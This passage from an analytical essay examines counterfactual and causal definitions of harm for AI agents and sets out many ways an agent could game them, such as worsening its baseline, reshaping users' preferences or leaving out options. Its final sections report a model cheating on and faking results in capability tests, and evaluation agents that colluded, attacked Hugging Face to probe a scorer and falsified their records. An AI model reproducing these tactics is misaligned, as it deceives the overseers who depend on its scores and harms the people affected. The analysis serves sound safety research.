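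Richens and colleagues reply that researchers have long measured the effects of treatments along particular paths, and that the definition of such an effect never determines which paths to study. They regard the choice of paths as part of the question being asked. Whether shooting Bob was harmful in itself is a different question from whether it left him worse off overall, and the two can have different answers. They add that Beckers and colleagues' definition also requires an input it doesn't determine, the default utility.

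This seems right as a defence of the mathematics, but someone with a stake in the answer could still choose the question. Beckers and colleagues avoid that choice because their definition takes into account every set of variables we might hold fixed. But the modeller can still affect the result by deciding which variables to include.

A case that Richens and colleagues use against the rival definition shows how. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to help him if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so Richens and colleagues think the officer did him no harm. But by the rival definition, with the soldier's survival as the default, the officer harmed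 him, because we can hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot and then suppose that the officer attempted the rescue. The second sharpshooter wouldn't shoot either, and the soldier would live.

Suppose the modeller replaces the two sharpshooters with one variable for whether anybody shoots. (Richens and colleagues don't consider this version.) Somebody shoots whatever the officer does, so the soldier dies if the variable is held at its actual value. The officer's decision is no longer a cause by itself, and the harm disappears. Merging the variables removes a harm that Richens and colleagues think was never there, whereas leaving out variables in the case of Batman's heart attack hid a harm that most people recognise. A rule requiring the most detailed model possible would therefore help in some cases and cause mistakes in others.

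Whether a definition finds harm also depends on which event we ask about. Beckers and colleagues discuss Barney, who has a painful disease and takes pill A but not pill B. Pill A partly cures him. Both pills together would have cured him completely, and without pill A nothing would have helped. They conclude that taking pill A didn't harm him. But their definition implies that skipping pill B did harm him if the default is a complete cure. An agent that gave patients pill A and withheld pill B could therefore pass an audit that examined only the treatments it had given.

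### Whose utility, and which losses?

Beckers and colleagues usually measure harm by the affected person's own utility, but they allow exceptions. They suggest that when a parent refuses to give a child ice cream, we might use the parent's view of what is good for the child. An agent could abuse this exception. Suppose it manages an elderly man's savings and asks his heirs to rate the outcomes on his behalf. They might rate cancelling his home care highly because it leaves them more money.

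A utility function can also omit a loss. When Beckers and colleagues model Betty's rescue from the river with only two options, they give the outcome only two values, drowned and saved, so the model leaves out her broken arm. Similarly, if a hospital measured harm by predicting years of healthy life from brain scans, its agent would incur no penalty for choosing a drug that caused constant nausea, as long as the nausea didn't show on a scan. The hospital could ask patients to report any problem in their own words, but this would miss losses they didn't notice or didn't connect with the drug.

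### Changing what people want

An agent may be able to change a person's preferences so that she no longer regards a loss as one. Suppose a woman rates an evening with friends at 10 and an evening of computer games at 4. A games company's agent sends her carefully timed messages for three months. By the end she plays every evening and rates an evening with friends at 3 and an evening of games at 5. If the agent had left her alone, she would still be seeing her friends.

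The harm per evening depends on which preferences we use:

| Preferences | Evening with friends | Evening of games | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old preferences for both | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| New preferences for both | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Old for what would have happened, new for what did | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A company that surveyed its customers after three months would get the result in the second row without falsifying anything. The agent could help by choosing when to send the survey.

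The third row rates each way of life by the preferences she would have while living it. This may seem the most natural choice, and Definition 3 allows it because utility can depend on anything the action affects, including preferences. But the agent could then reduce the harm to zero by making her more enthusiastic about games. If she came to rate an evening of games at 12, she would seem better off than with her friends. The comparison also assumes that her 12 now and her 10 three months ago are on the same scale, which is hard to check.

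Richens and colleagues compare their work with path-specific objectives, which stop an agent from gaining by influencing its users' preferences. They note that these objectives are still indifferent to harm, and suggest combining them with a path-specific measure of harm. The combination would still need a rule about which preferences to use.

Fixing preferences at an earlier date gives the first row, and the harm stays at 6 however much she comes to enjoy the games. The designer has to choose a date before the agent first contacts her, or the agent can change her preferences before anyone records them. But some changes in preferences are good for people, and this method can count them as harm. Suppose a smoker rates an evening with cigarettes at 5 and one without them at 2. An agent helps her quit, and a year later she rates the same evenings at 0 and 6. By her old preferences, the agent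 harmed her by 3 every evening, although she is glad it helped.

We could make an exception for changes that a person asked for in advance, which would cover a smoker who wanted to quit. But the games company would then have a reason to add a line to its sign-up form in which customers ask the agent to "help me discover new interests".

Alternatively, we could use the preferences she would have had if the agent had followed its default, much as Farquhar and colleagues do for parts of the world that an agent shouldn't try to influence. If she would have lost interest in her friends anyway, because she was about to move to another city, we wouldn't blame the agent for it. But this requires a causal model of how her tastes would have developed. The games company could supply one in which most of its customers were already losing interest in their friends, and a trial could test this claim only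 for the average customer. It couldn't show which of the customers who now play every evening would have done so without the messages.

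## Do stricter or simpler definitions close the gaps?

Instead of choosing the default, causal paths and causal model for a harm score, a designer could count the greatest harm found over every default, every set of paths and every plausible model. We can call this worst-case harm. Or the designer could stop asking what would otherwise have happened to each person and compare only average outcomes. Worst-case harm is stricter than Definition 3 of Richens and colleagues, and comparing averages is simpler. (Scores below without a named source again follow from the published definitions.)

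### Trying every default

Richens and colleagues can reproduce Beckers and colleagues' verdict in simple cases by taking the largest harm over all defaults and using the default utility as a cutoff. They argue that this also works for strict harm in more complicated cases, because condition H3 compares what happened with the outcome of a real alternative, holding nothing else fixed.

The argument fails when the alternative would have been exactly as bad. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, Batman's heart attack strictly harmed him, but the maximum over defaults is zero.

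To see what the maximum does to an agent's choices, we can apply it to the two-treatment example:

| Option | Share who die | Share who die but would have lived under another option |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Only 4% of patients would die under all three options, so almost every death counts as harm. This avoids an objection Beckers and colleagues make to using no treatment as the default, which is that a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody. Here, withholding treatment has by far the highest harm score. Using the maximum also counts harm by the agent that loosened a valve and sold the repair. Even if we start measuring on day 2, the agent could have tightened the valve for free, leaving the tenant at 10 instead of 6, so the sale did a harm of 4.

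But the two treatments now have the same score, although treatment 2 kills people who would have recovered untreated and treatment 1 doesn't. This isn't a coincidence. Let $U_a$ be a person's utility if the agent takes action $a$, and let $a'$ range over all the available actions. The expected worst-case harm of $a$ over defaults is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}U_{a'}\big]-\mathbb{E}[U_a]$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the action with the least worst-case harm is the one with the highest expected utility, and a larger $\lambda$ doesn't change the ranking. Trying every default therefore gives the agent the objective that Richens and colleagues wanted to replace. If we add the cutoff, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores any utility above the default level, so it can still take whatever people have above that level.

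Beckers and colleagues also hold facts fixed, which is why their figure is 0.16 for treatment 1 but 0.2 for treatment 2. The extra 0.04 comes from patients who would have died under every option but whom treatment 2 killed before the disease could.

Richens and colleagues think both figures misdescribe medicine. If treatment 1 fails a patient whom treatment 2 would have cured, we would normally say it was less effective for her, not that it harmed her. They accept that the maximum may suit a doctor who can observe everything relevant about the patient and could always pick the best treatment.

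Considering every plausible causal model raises the scores further. In the most pessimistic model that fits the survival rates, each patient who dies would have survived under another option. Every death then counts as harm, so the scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. A rule that forbids any action with an expected harm above 0.1 would forbid both treatments and also withholding treatment.

### The drowning soldier

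Taking the maximum over causal paths causes a different problem, which Richens and colleagues illustrate with the officer who leaves a soldier to drown. The model has four variables:

- $R=1$ if the officer attempts a rescue.
- $S_1=1$ if the first sharpshooter fires, which he does only if there is a rescue attempt, so $S_1=R$.
- $S_2=1$ if the second sharpshooter fires, which he does only if there isn't, so $S_2=1-R$.
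- $D=0$ if the soldier lives, which requires $R=1$, $S_1=0$ and $S_2=0$. Otherwise $D=1$.

The officer stays on the bank, so $R=0$, $S_1=0$, $S_2=1$ and $D=1$. Let the soldier's utility be 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies.

By Definition 3, the harm is zero with any default, because $D=1$ whatever the officer does.

Beckers and colleagues' definition requires a default utility. It has to be above 0, or the sharpshooter who killed the soldier would not have harmed him. H1 therefore holds for the officer as well. For H2, we hold $S_1$ at its actual value of 0 and set $R=1$. This gives $S_2=0$ and $D=0$, so the officer's decision was an actual cause of the death and harmed the soldier. The path-specific measure gives the same answer if we leave out the arrow from $R$ to $S_1$, so taking the maximum over all sets of paths also gives a harm of 1.

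Restricting the rule to strict harm doesn't help. With nothing held fixed, the soldier would have died even if a rescue had been attempted, so the two outcomes tie, and H3 allows ties.

Suppose a machine is in the officer's position and its designer has forbidden it to cause harm. If it attempts the rescue, the first sharpshooter kills the soldier. But the attempt doesn't count as a cause of his death, because he would have died without it, whatever else we held fixed. The machine must therefore attempt a rescue that will predictably fail.

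Beckers and colleagues discuss a related case where no option is allowed. An officer can order two soldiers to shoot a suspected enemy or give no order. One soldier is a spy who does the opposite of what the officer wants, so exactly one of them shoots either way. If the officer gives the order, we can hold fixed that the spy didn't shoot, which makes the order a cause of the death. If he gives no order, we can hold fixed that the loyal soldier didn't shoot, which makes his silence a cause. Beckers and colleagues find it natural to blame the order but much less plausible to blame the silence. They acknowledge that researchers haven't fully solved how to define actual causation. They suggest that norms could separate the two verdicts, but leave this aside because the difficulty isn't specific to harm.

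### Alice keeps her golf club

In the other counterexample, Alice keeps her golf clubs without knowing that Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding a golf club. Let Bob's utility be 0 if Eve robs him, 1 if she doesn't and he has no clubs, and 2 if she doesn't and he has Alice's clubs. With a default utility of 1, the formula in *Quantifying Harm* gives $\min(1,2)-0=1$ for Alice's decision. Eve's robbery also scores 1, so the two acts are equally harmful under the formula.

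Richens and colleagues think that Alice merely failed to benefit Bob. Beckers and colleagues think she harmed him but did nothing wrong. They say that causing someone to be robbed is quite different from causing him not to have golf clubs, and that calling something harmful isn't a moral judgement. A forest fire, for example, can harm people, though nobody blames it.

That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes harm a poor thing to penalise. Suppose a sports shop's agent knows that one customer in 1,000 would avoid a robbery by carrying a club. Not giving a customer a club then does that customer an expected harm of 0.001. If the limit on expected harm were strict enough, the agent would have to give a club to everyone who came in. A court can find harm first and consider blame afterwards, but a penalty on harm applies to the agent whether or not it deserves blame.

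### How exceptions bring the loopholes back

A designer whose agent has no permitted action will add exceptions. One natural exception lets the agent take the least harmful option when every option breaks the limit. This gives the agent a reason to get rid of its harmless options. Suppose the heating agent earns a commission on new boilers, and a tenant's boiler needs only a £2 washer. The agent lets its stock of washers run out. It can then either leave the tenant with a flood or sell her a boiler she shouldn't have needed. Selling the boiler is less harmful, so the exception permits it.

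The designer could stop counting inaction as harm. That would excuse Alice and the shop, but also the agent that waits for a valve to wear out. Exempting harm that comes about through another person's free choice would excuse Alice too, but also anyone who recruits an accomplice. The designer could also ignore alternatives that the agent had no way of knowing were better. Treatment 1 would then not count as harming patients whom only treatment 2 could have cured, but an agent could avoid penalties by not running the tests that would identify these patients.

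Taking the maximum also makes the list of options more important. With a default fixed in advance, an agent gains nothing by leaving other options out of the model. If we compare its action with every listed option, each omission may lower its harm score. The billing agent that lists only a 50-pound and a 100-pound charge counts as doing no harm when it charges 50 pounds, even though we tried every default in the model.

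### Comparing averages instead

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, define a simpler measure, which they call interventionist harm. It exists if patients with the same relevant features have a lower expected utility with the treatment than without it:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_a\mid l]<\mathbb{E}[U_{\bar a}\mid l]$$

Here $l$ stands for the features that the doctor has measured and for which she knows whether the treatment helps or hurts on average. The definition determines only whether there is harm, so to turn it into a penalty we can use the size of the shortfall, $\max\{0,\;\mathbb{E}[U_{\bar a}\mid l]-\mathbb{E}[U_a\mid l]\}$. This formula averages before taking the maximum, whereas Definition 3 takes the maximum in each possible case and then averages.

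Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics already works this way. When the outcome is uncertain, a doctor breaks the duty not to harm by departing from the standard of due care. Regulators and doctors often accept a new treatment as meeting that standard when a trial shows it is no worse on average than the old one. The new treatment may kill some patients who would have survived on the old one, but we wouldn't say a doctor who prescribed it had broken that duty.

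The advantage of this measure is that a trial can estimate it without assuming anything about how the same patient would have fared both with and without treatment. The agent that claimed its treatment killed nobody therefore does not benefit from that claim. A trial can also estimate a counterfactual objective, but only if the objective satisfies a condition called gain equality. The gain from treating someone the treatment would save, plus the negative gain from treating someone it would kill, must equal the total gain from treating someone who would live either way and someone who would die either way. With harm-penalized utility, the first total is $1-(1+\lambda)=-\lambda$ and the second is zero, so any extra weight on harm makes the objective depend on facts that no trial can measure.

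Averages also can't produce the cycle of tuberculosis treatments that Sawant and Stensrud describe. And they leave out chance differences between two futures, which would otherwise count as harm in a chaotic environment.

The drawback is that treatment 1 and treatment 2 become equal again, each with an interventionist harm of zero. An agent that earns a small commission on treatment 2 would choose it at any $\lambda$, and one patient in ten would die who would have recovered untreated. More generally, a gain to one person can now cancel a loss to another with the same features. Alice's investment assistant could also multiply her stake by twenty with no measured harm, since her expected return would rise from 100 to 2,000 dollars. The designer could prevent this with a utility function in which large losses count for more than equal gains, but that wouldn't distinguish the two treatments.

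An agent can also keep harm from being counted by not measuring things. In the genetic marker example, treating a carrier counts as interventionist harm if the doctor tests for the marker. Without the test, carriers are part of a group that benefits on average, so treating them doesn't count as harm. An agent paid for each patient it treats therefore has an incentive not to test anyone. It could also cause losses too small for a trial to detect in practice. A trial would need about 2.5 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 80% to 79.9%.

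Averaging doesn't stop the baseline attacks, because they don't depend on individual counterfactuals. For example, if we measure harm from day 2, selling the tenant a repair for the loosened valve still counts as harmless.

### Is the individual comparison worth keeping?

Judea Pearl, who did much to develop structural causal models, and his co-author Scott Mueller defend the individual comparison. According to Dawid and Senn's *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Mueller and Pearl think we should ideally treat the patients who would recover with treatment but not without it. Treating someone who would have the same outcome either way is wasteful, and treating someone who would have recovered only without treatment is harmful. We can't identify these people with certainty, so Mueller and Pearl use the probabilities of benefit and harm instead. Beckers and colleagues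 read them as giving harm more weight than benefit, which amounts to a harm-penalized utility with no treatment as the default.

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. If we know nothing else that distinguishes the patients, treating them all gives the most recoveries. These rates are consistent with any probability of harm from 0 to 0.21. If it is 0.21, the probability of benefit is 0.49, and a harm-penalized agent refuses to treat whenever $\lambda$ is above about 1.33. For every 100 patients it leaves untreated, 28 fewer recover. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

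They also doubt that there is a fact about what would have happened to a particular patient, unless the present state of the universe fully determines its future. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces the dispute to whether we can turn any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one by adding unobserved variables. Pearl thinks we can, and Dawid denies it.

Mueller and Pearl have a good reply to the charge that individual harm is unknowable. They point out that data from ordinary practice can narrow the range of possible values for its probability. Suppose half of all patients choose treatment when given the choice. All of them survive, as do 90% of those who refuse it. In a trial that assigns treatment at random to people from the same population, 80% survive with treatment and 50% without it. The 80% is the average of the 100% rate among people who wanted treatment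 and an unknown rate among the equally large group who didn't, so the unknown rate must be 60%. Similarly, people who want treatment but don't get it must have a survival rate of 10%.

These survival rates are the same as in the genetic marker example, with the patients' wishes in place of the marker. The treatment therefore kills between 15% and 20% of all patients, whereas the trial alone was consistent with anything from 0% to 20%.

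Sarvet and Stensrud analyze the same data without counterfactuals. A doctor can ask whether a patient wants the treatment, and among patients who don't, the treatment lowers survival from 90% to 60%, which is interventionist harm. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), a reply to Mueller and Pearl, Sarvet and Stensrud claim a general result that the two kinds of analysis always agree on whether there is harm. They conclude that both sides would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

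The choice between treatments 1 and 2 is controversial because no measured feature shows which patients treatment 2 will kill. The example supports Mueller and Pearl's objection to the idea that a rational person might ignore counterfactuals altogether. A treatment that changes nobody's outcome has the same average effect as one that saves ten people and kills ten others, so someone who cares which of these a hospital uses cares about something that averages leave out.

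A designer could maximise expected utility and use counterfactual harm only to break ties. The agent would then choose treatment 1, and Dawid and Senn's objection wouldn't apply, because breaking a tie doesn't reduce recoveries. But if treatment 2 cured 80.1% of patients instead of 80%, there would be no tie and the agent would choose it. The tie-break would also depend on a causal model that the trial couldn't confirm.

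### Attacks against remedies

The table compares each remedy with Definition 3 when the default is to do nothing from the current step on. In the table, worst-case harm means the maximum harm over defaults, paths and plausible models.

| Attack | Worst-case harm | Interventionist harm |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening the default and selling a repair | **Narrowed.** The sale counts as harm if the model includes a free repair. | **Open.** The tenant still expects to do worse without the repair. |
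| Harm by neglect | **Closed** for any neglected action in the model, though innocent failures to help count too. | **Open.** Doing nothing is still the default. |
| Arranging a second cause of the loss | **Closed.** We can hold fixed that the second cause never took effect. | **Open.** The average loss is the same either way. |
| Delaying the loss past the horizon | **Open.** No default or path brings the later years into the score. | **Open.** A ten-year trial of the insulating foam would find only savings. |
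| Splitting the loss into small pieces | **Made worse.** Frequent false alarms give the designer more reason to exempt small harms. | **Narrowed.** Averages can't produce a cycle, but trials miss very small losses. |
| Hiding a loss behind a benefit | **Narrowed.** The harm appears if the model includes the benefit without the loss. | **Made worse.** One person's gain can now cancel another's loss. |
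| Passing harm through others | **Closed.** Some set of paths reveals the harm, but it also implicates the map service that gave Eve directions. | **Narrowed.** A trial can measure what a misleading message costs on average, but robbing Bob just before Eve would still scores zero. |
| Choosing favourable assumptions about hidden facts | **Narrowed.** An optimistic model doesn't lower the maximum unless the agent can have the others ruled implausible. | **Closed.** The score uses only averages that a trial can measure. |
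| Leaving out options or measurements | **Made worse.** Each missing option may lower the maximum. | **Made worse.** Without a test, the victims disappear into a group that benefits. |
| Changing what people want | **Open.** The utility function is still an input. | **Open.** The utility function is still an input. |

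## Have AI systems been seen gaming a definition of harm?

There seems to be no published experiment in which a trained agent gamed a counterfactual or causal measure of harm. The attacks in the table come from working through definitions on paper. The lack of experimental examples is weak evidence about what agents would do, because few people have built systems that use these measures. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, described the machine-learning literature on counterfactual harm as "still quite small". Experimenters also tend to check a system's harm with the same formula they trained it on, so an agent that gamed the formula would do well on the check.

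The gridworld agents exploited a baseline when they withheld sushi or put a rescued vase back on its belt, but their penalties measured changes to the world or to the agent's options, not anyone's welfare. Researchers know this kind of exploitation well. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews it, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses inaction from the current step as its baseline partly to avoid it.

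### A baseline the agent can't touch

In their aripiprazole study, Richens and colleagues measured harm against a dose of zero. If $a$ is the daily dose and $y$ the reduction in symptoms, their model is

$$y=\theta_1 a+\theta_2 f(a)+\varepsilon$$

where $f$ is a smooth curve, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ vary at random, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A counterfactual keeps the hidden factors fixed, so $\varepsilon$ is the same with and without the drug and cancels out. The drug's effect then has a normal distribution with some mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the expected harm is

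$$s\,\varphi(m/s)-m\,\Phi(-m/s)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to the left of a point. (Richens and colleagues derive their own formula in an appendix. This version follows from the model above.)

The formula helps to explain why they could reduce harm while losing so little of the average effect. With made-up figures, if the average effect is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, the expected harm is 0.042. Reducing the standard deviation by a fifth, to 4, cuts the expected harm by about four-fifths, to 0.008, because harm comes only from the far tail of the distribution. In the aripiprazole model, outcomes vary more at higher doses, so a slightly lower dose shortens the tail with little loss of average effect.

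The 90% cut in harm for a 2% loss of effect comes from a curve that Richens and colleagues plotted for a range of lower doses. On the same curve, halving the harm reduces the effect by only 0.2%. They don't give the corresponding figures for 17.3 milligrams a day, the best dose at $\lambda=100$.

The study is good evidence that a penalty can change a decision with little loss. But the algorithm made only one decision and couldn't alter the baseline or the model, so the study couldn't have detected an agent worsening its baseline.

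Straitouri and colleagues used a baseline that is nearly as safe. Their system helps people classify images by giving them a short list of labels they must choose from. It does harm when someone who would have been right unaided gets the answer wrong because of the list. The baseline is people's unaided answers, which the researchers can collect before anyone uses the system.

The study used 32,431 answers from 145 people who had to sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, and a second dataset of 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who chose from various lists of those categories. Its method sets the length of the lists to keep average harm below a chosen limit, such as 1% or 5%. It usually succeeded, but every system that shortened the list did some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded the 1% limit.

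Straitouri and colleagues calculate harm from unaided answers alone by assuming that anyone who would have chosen the right label would still choose it if wrong labels were removed. No experiment can verify this for individuals. They also offer a weaker assumption that experiments can check, but it gives only a range for the harm, and that range is often wide.

The system can't change answers that people have already given, but it might change later ones. Suppose a hospital recalibrated such a system every year. Doctors who had come to rely on the lists might do worse without them, and the system's measured harm would then fall because the doctors had lost skill. Straitouri and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the people and images come from a fixed distribution.

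### Learning to drive with the brakes as a default

An agent that acts repeatedly has more chances to affect its baseline. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, trained agents in two simulated driving tasks, steering a rover round a U-shaped track with uncertain grip and parking a tractor with a trailer. The default policy braked as hard as possible while steering towards the middle of the track in the first task and keeping the wheels at the same angle in the second.

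They wanted to avoid penalising an agent for crashes it couldn't prevent. In ordinary constrained training, the penalty's weight rises until the agent obeys the constraint. If some crashes are unavoidable, the weight can keep rising and disrupt learning. Their harm constraint instead compares the agent's violations with those of the default policy. In simplified form, the harm at state $s$ is

$$H(s)=\mathbb E\big[\max\{0,\;C_{\text{agent}}(s)-\max\{0,\,C_{\text{default}}(s)\}\}\big]$$

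where $C$ is the worst later breach of the safety limit, with distant breaches discounted. A negative $C$ means that the vehicle stays within the limit. The inner maximum means that the agent doesn't have to keep a wider margin than the default would. The simulator reruns the default with the same random disturbances, so it can calculate the counterfactual without guessing at hidden facts.

The agent can influence this baseline, because the simulator restarts the default from every state the agent reaches. If the rover speeds towards a wall until braking is useless, it does no harm from then on by this measure. But the constraint applies to the largest discounted $H$ over the whole episode. In the last state from which braking would have worked, the agent crashes and the default doesn't, so the harm there is positive. Making the default worse therefore doesn't hide the crash. (Vaskov and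 colleagues don't discuss this kind of manipulation. The argument follows from their formula.)

The same rule would count the heating agent's harm, which is zero when measured from day 2 but not when measured from day 1. It would also count the 20-pound fee that the electricity agent added after finding its customer a cheap contract. A comparison with inaction from the start misses that fee.

Vaskov and colleagues tested ten kinds of constraint, and the table gives results for five. "Harm" is the chance that the agent did harm relative to the default. "Safe" covers only the starting states from which the default would have stayed within the limit, and is the share of those from which the agent also did.

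| Constraint on the agent | Rover: harm | Rover: safe | Trailer: harm | Trailer: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance of any violation, trained from easy starts | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Violations no worse than the default's, averaged over all starts | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Violations no worse than the default's on average, from each state | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| No counterfactual harm, by size | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
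| No counterfactual harm, by probability | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.93 |

In each task, a harm constraint gave the lowest chance of harm, but the version that did best differed between tasks. Constraining the probability of harm worked best for the rover and poorly for the trailer. Vaskov and colleagues explain that an agent parking the trailer could avoid harm entirely only by braking at exactly the maximum rate, which agents rarely tried under their training method.

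There is no sign that these agents gamed the measure. In the trailer task, the agent with a constraint on the size of harm also had the fewest and least severe violations overall, and counting violations doesn't require a default. An agent that had only exploited a flaw in the comparison with braking would probably have had more violations or more severe ones.

The second row of the table shows the closest published result to gaming. In the trailer task, this agent broke the safety limit from a fifth of the starting states where braking would have kept it safe, yet Vaskov and colleagues report that it satisfied its constraint. They attribute this to averaging across starting states, which lets an agent make up for avoidable crashes from some states by doing better than the default from others.

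Here, a trained agent met a formal safety standard, defined relative to a baseline, while causing many crashes it could have avoided. This isn't direct evidence of gaming a counterfactual harm measure, because the constraint compared only averages. It is also unclear whether the agent gained anything, since it reached its parking spot safely less often than any of the others.

The harm constraint still has two weaknesses. Braking is a poor response to some dangers, and a crash that braking wouldn't have prevented counts as harmless even if the agent could have swerved. The simulator also runs the default, braking, for only four or five steps, then uses a learned estimate of what would follow. If that estimate exaggerated the danger of braking in some states, an agent could lower its measured harm by driving into them. Vaskov and colleagues don't report this happening.

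### Treatments that change the next comparison

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies a harm penalty to a long series of medical decisions. In its HIV dataset, a policy chooses one of four drug combinations for each patient every month, and the baseline is one fixed combination. Across the penalties and assumptions that Li, Wu and Shi tried, the estimated harm rate fell from 0.268 to between 0.065 and 0.130, and the average outcome fell from 6.06 to between 4.90 and 5.70. The treatments in the original data did worse on both measures, with a harm rate of 0.383 and an average outcome of 3.35.

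Each month's comparison starts from the patient's current state, which depends on her earlier treatment. The policy can therefore change how well the baseline combination would work, though it can't change which combination is the baseline.

One of the paper's simulations shows how large this effect can be. In state $X$, the reference action gives an outcome of $0.3+0.4X$ and the alternative gives $0.3-0.2X$. Ignoring noise, both give 0.3 when $X=0$. Taking the reference action then moves $X$ to −0.2, where the reference action would next give 0.22. Taking the alternative moves $X$ to 0.1, where the reference action would next give 0.34. By choosing the reference action, an agent can therefore make the next baseline more than a third lower than it would otherwise be, without changing the current outcome.

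Li and colleagues don't test whether their policies exploited this. The policies' objective discouraged it somewhat by including the patient's later outcomes as well as the penalty. An agent that earned a commission on drugs, and whose objective included the patient's welfare only through the penalty, would have less incentive to keep her well between comparisons.

The harm rate also depends on how strongly a patient's outcome on one treatment would correlate with her outcome on the other, which no data can reveal. Suppose a new treatment is better by one standard deviation on average, and outcomes vary equally on both. Under the paper's formula, the new treatment harms 24% of patients if the correlation is 0, 16% if it is 0.5 and about 1% if it is 0.9.

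Li and colleagues recommend trying several values for the correlation, and they report results for 0, 0.5 and 1. But in their table, the policy without a penalty has a harm rate of 0.268 at all three values, although the formula implies the rate should change. They may have used a single correlation to evaluate every policy. If so, the results understate how uncertain the harm rate is.

For the HIV data, the same formula provides both the harm estimate and the penalty. If a policy had learned to treat patients in ways whose harm the formula underestimated, its estimated harm rate would still have fallen. As an independent check, doctors could review the patients' full histories without knowing which policy had treated them.

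### Exploiting other scores

There is much better evidence that current AI systems look for unintended ways to score well, but it comes from capability tests, in which nobody asked the systems to minimise a formal measure of harm.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counted the model as cheating when it exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies the task prohibited. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software.

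The result depended mostly on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Even the first has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. In its documentation for the model, which R&D World quotes, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

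METR could correct the score because it judged legitimate solutions by a standard separate from the score and could inspect what the model had done. A harm penalty needs the same kind of check, because if the formula is the only test of a plan, any plan that successfully exploits the formula will pass, as in the last row of the table.

Failing to detect gaming also doesn't prove that none occurred. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

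### A scorer that checks causes

A second case involves something closer to a causal test. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

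Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer and to reject any obtained by the wrong method. They called such a scorer "causal". METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't included the check, so the answers would have passed.

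Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, confirms in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that this was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents instead wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm also depends on the route to an outcome. When the agents thought a route would count against them, many of them tried to make their records show a different one. In the terms used earlier, submitting a correct answer obtained by an unintended route is gaming, while falsifying the record of that route is tampering. A stricter causal definition of harm could push an agent from gaming to tampering. A system that calculated the penalty from the altered records would miss the harm, though an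 auditor who restored the records would find it.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. If a scheme penalizes each agent separately for the harm it does, one agent might accept a large penalty so that a hundred others could avoid theirs. A penalty that would deter an agent concerned only with its own score might therefore not deter the group.

These comparisons go beyond what METR investigated. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their objective included no harm penalty to game. So we can't tell whether a penalty for harm to outsiders would have stopped the attack, or whether the agents would have looked for a way around that too.

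The evidence about their motives is also limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. This would matter for harm penalties because a system rewarded in training for exploiting one kind of score might be more likely to exploit another.

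### What a direct test would need

A simple experiment could test whether agents game a harm measure. A researcher could simulate the tenant's boiler and train several agents with the same reward, measuring harm from day 1 for some and from day 2 for others. If only the second group learned to break the boiler and sell the repair, that would be direct evidence of gaming. The researcher would judge the result by the tenant's final welfare, which the simulation records.

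This would show only that a model in training can find a loophole a researcher deliberately left open. A more informative experiment would use a realistic task, a harm measure its designers believed was sound, and human reviewers who never saw the harm scores. It would also vary the instructions, since METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.
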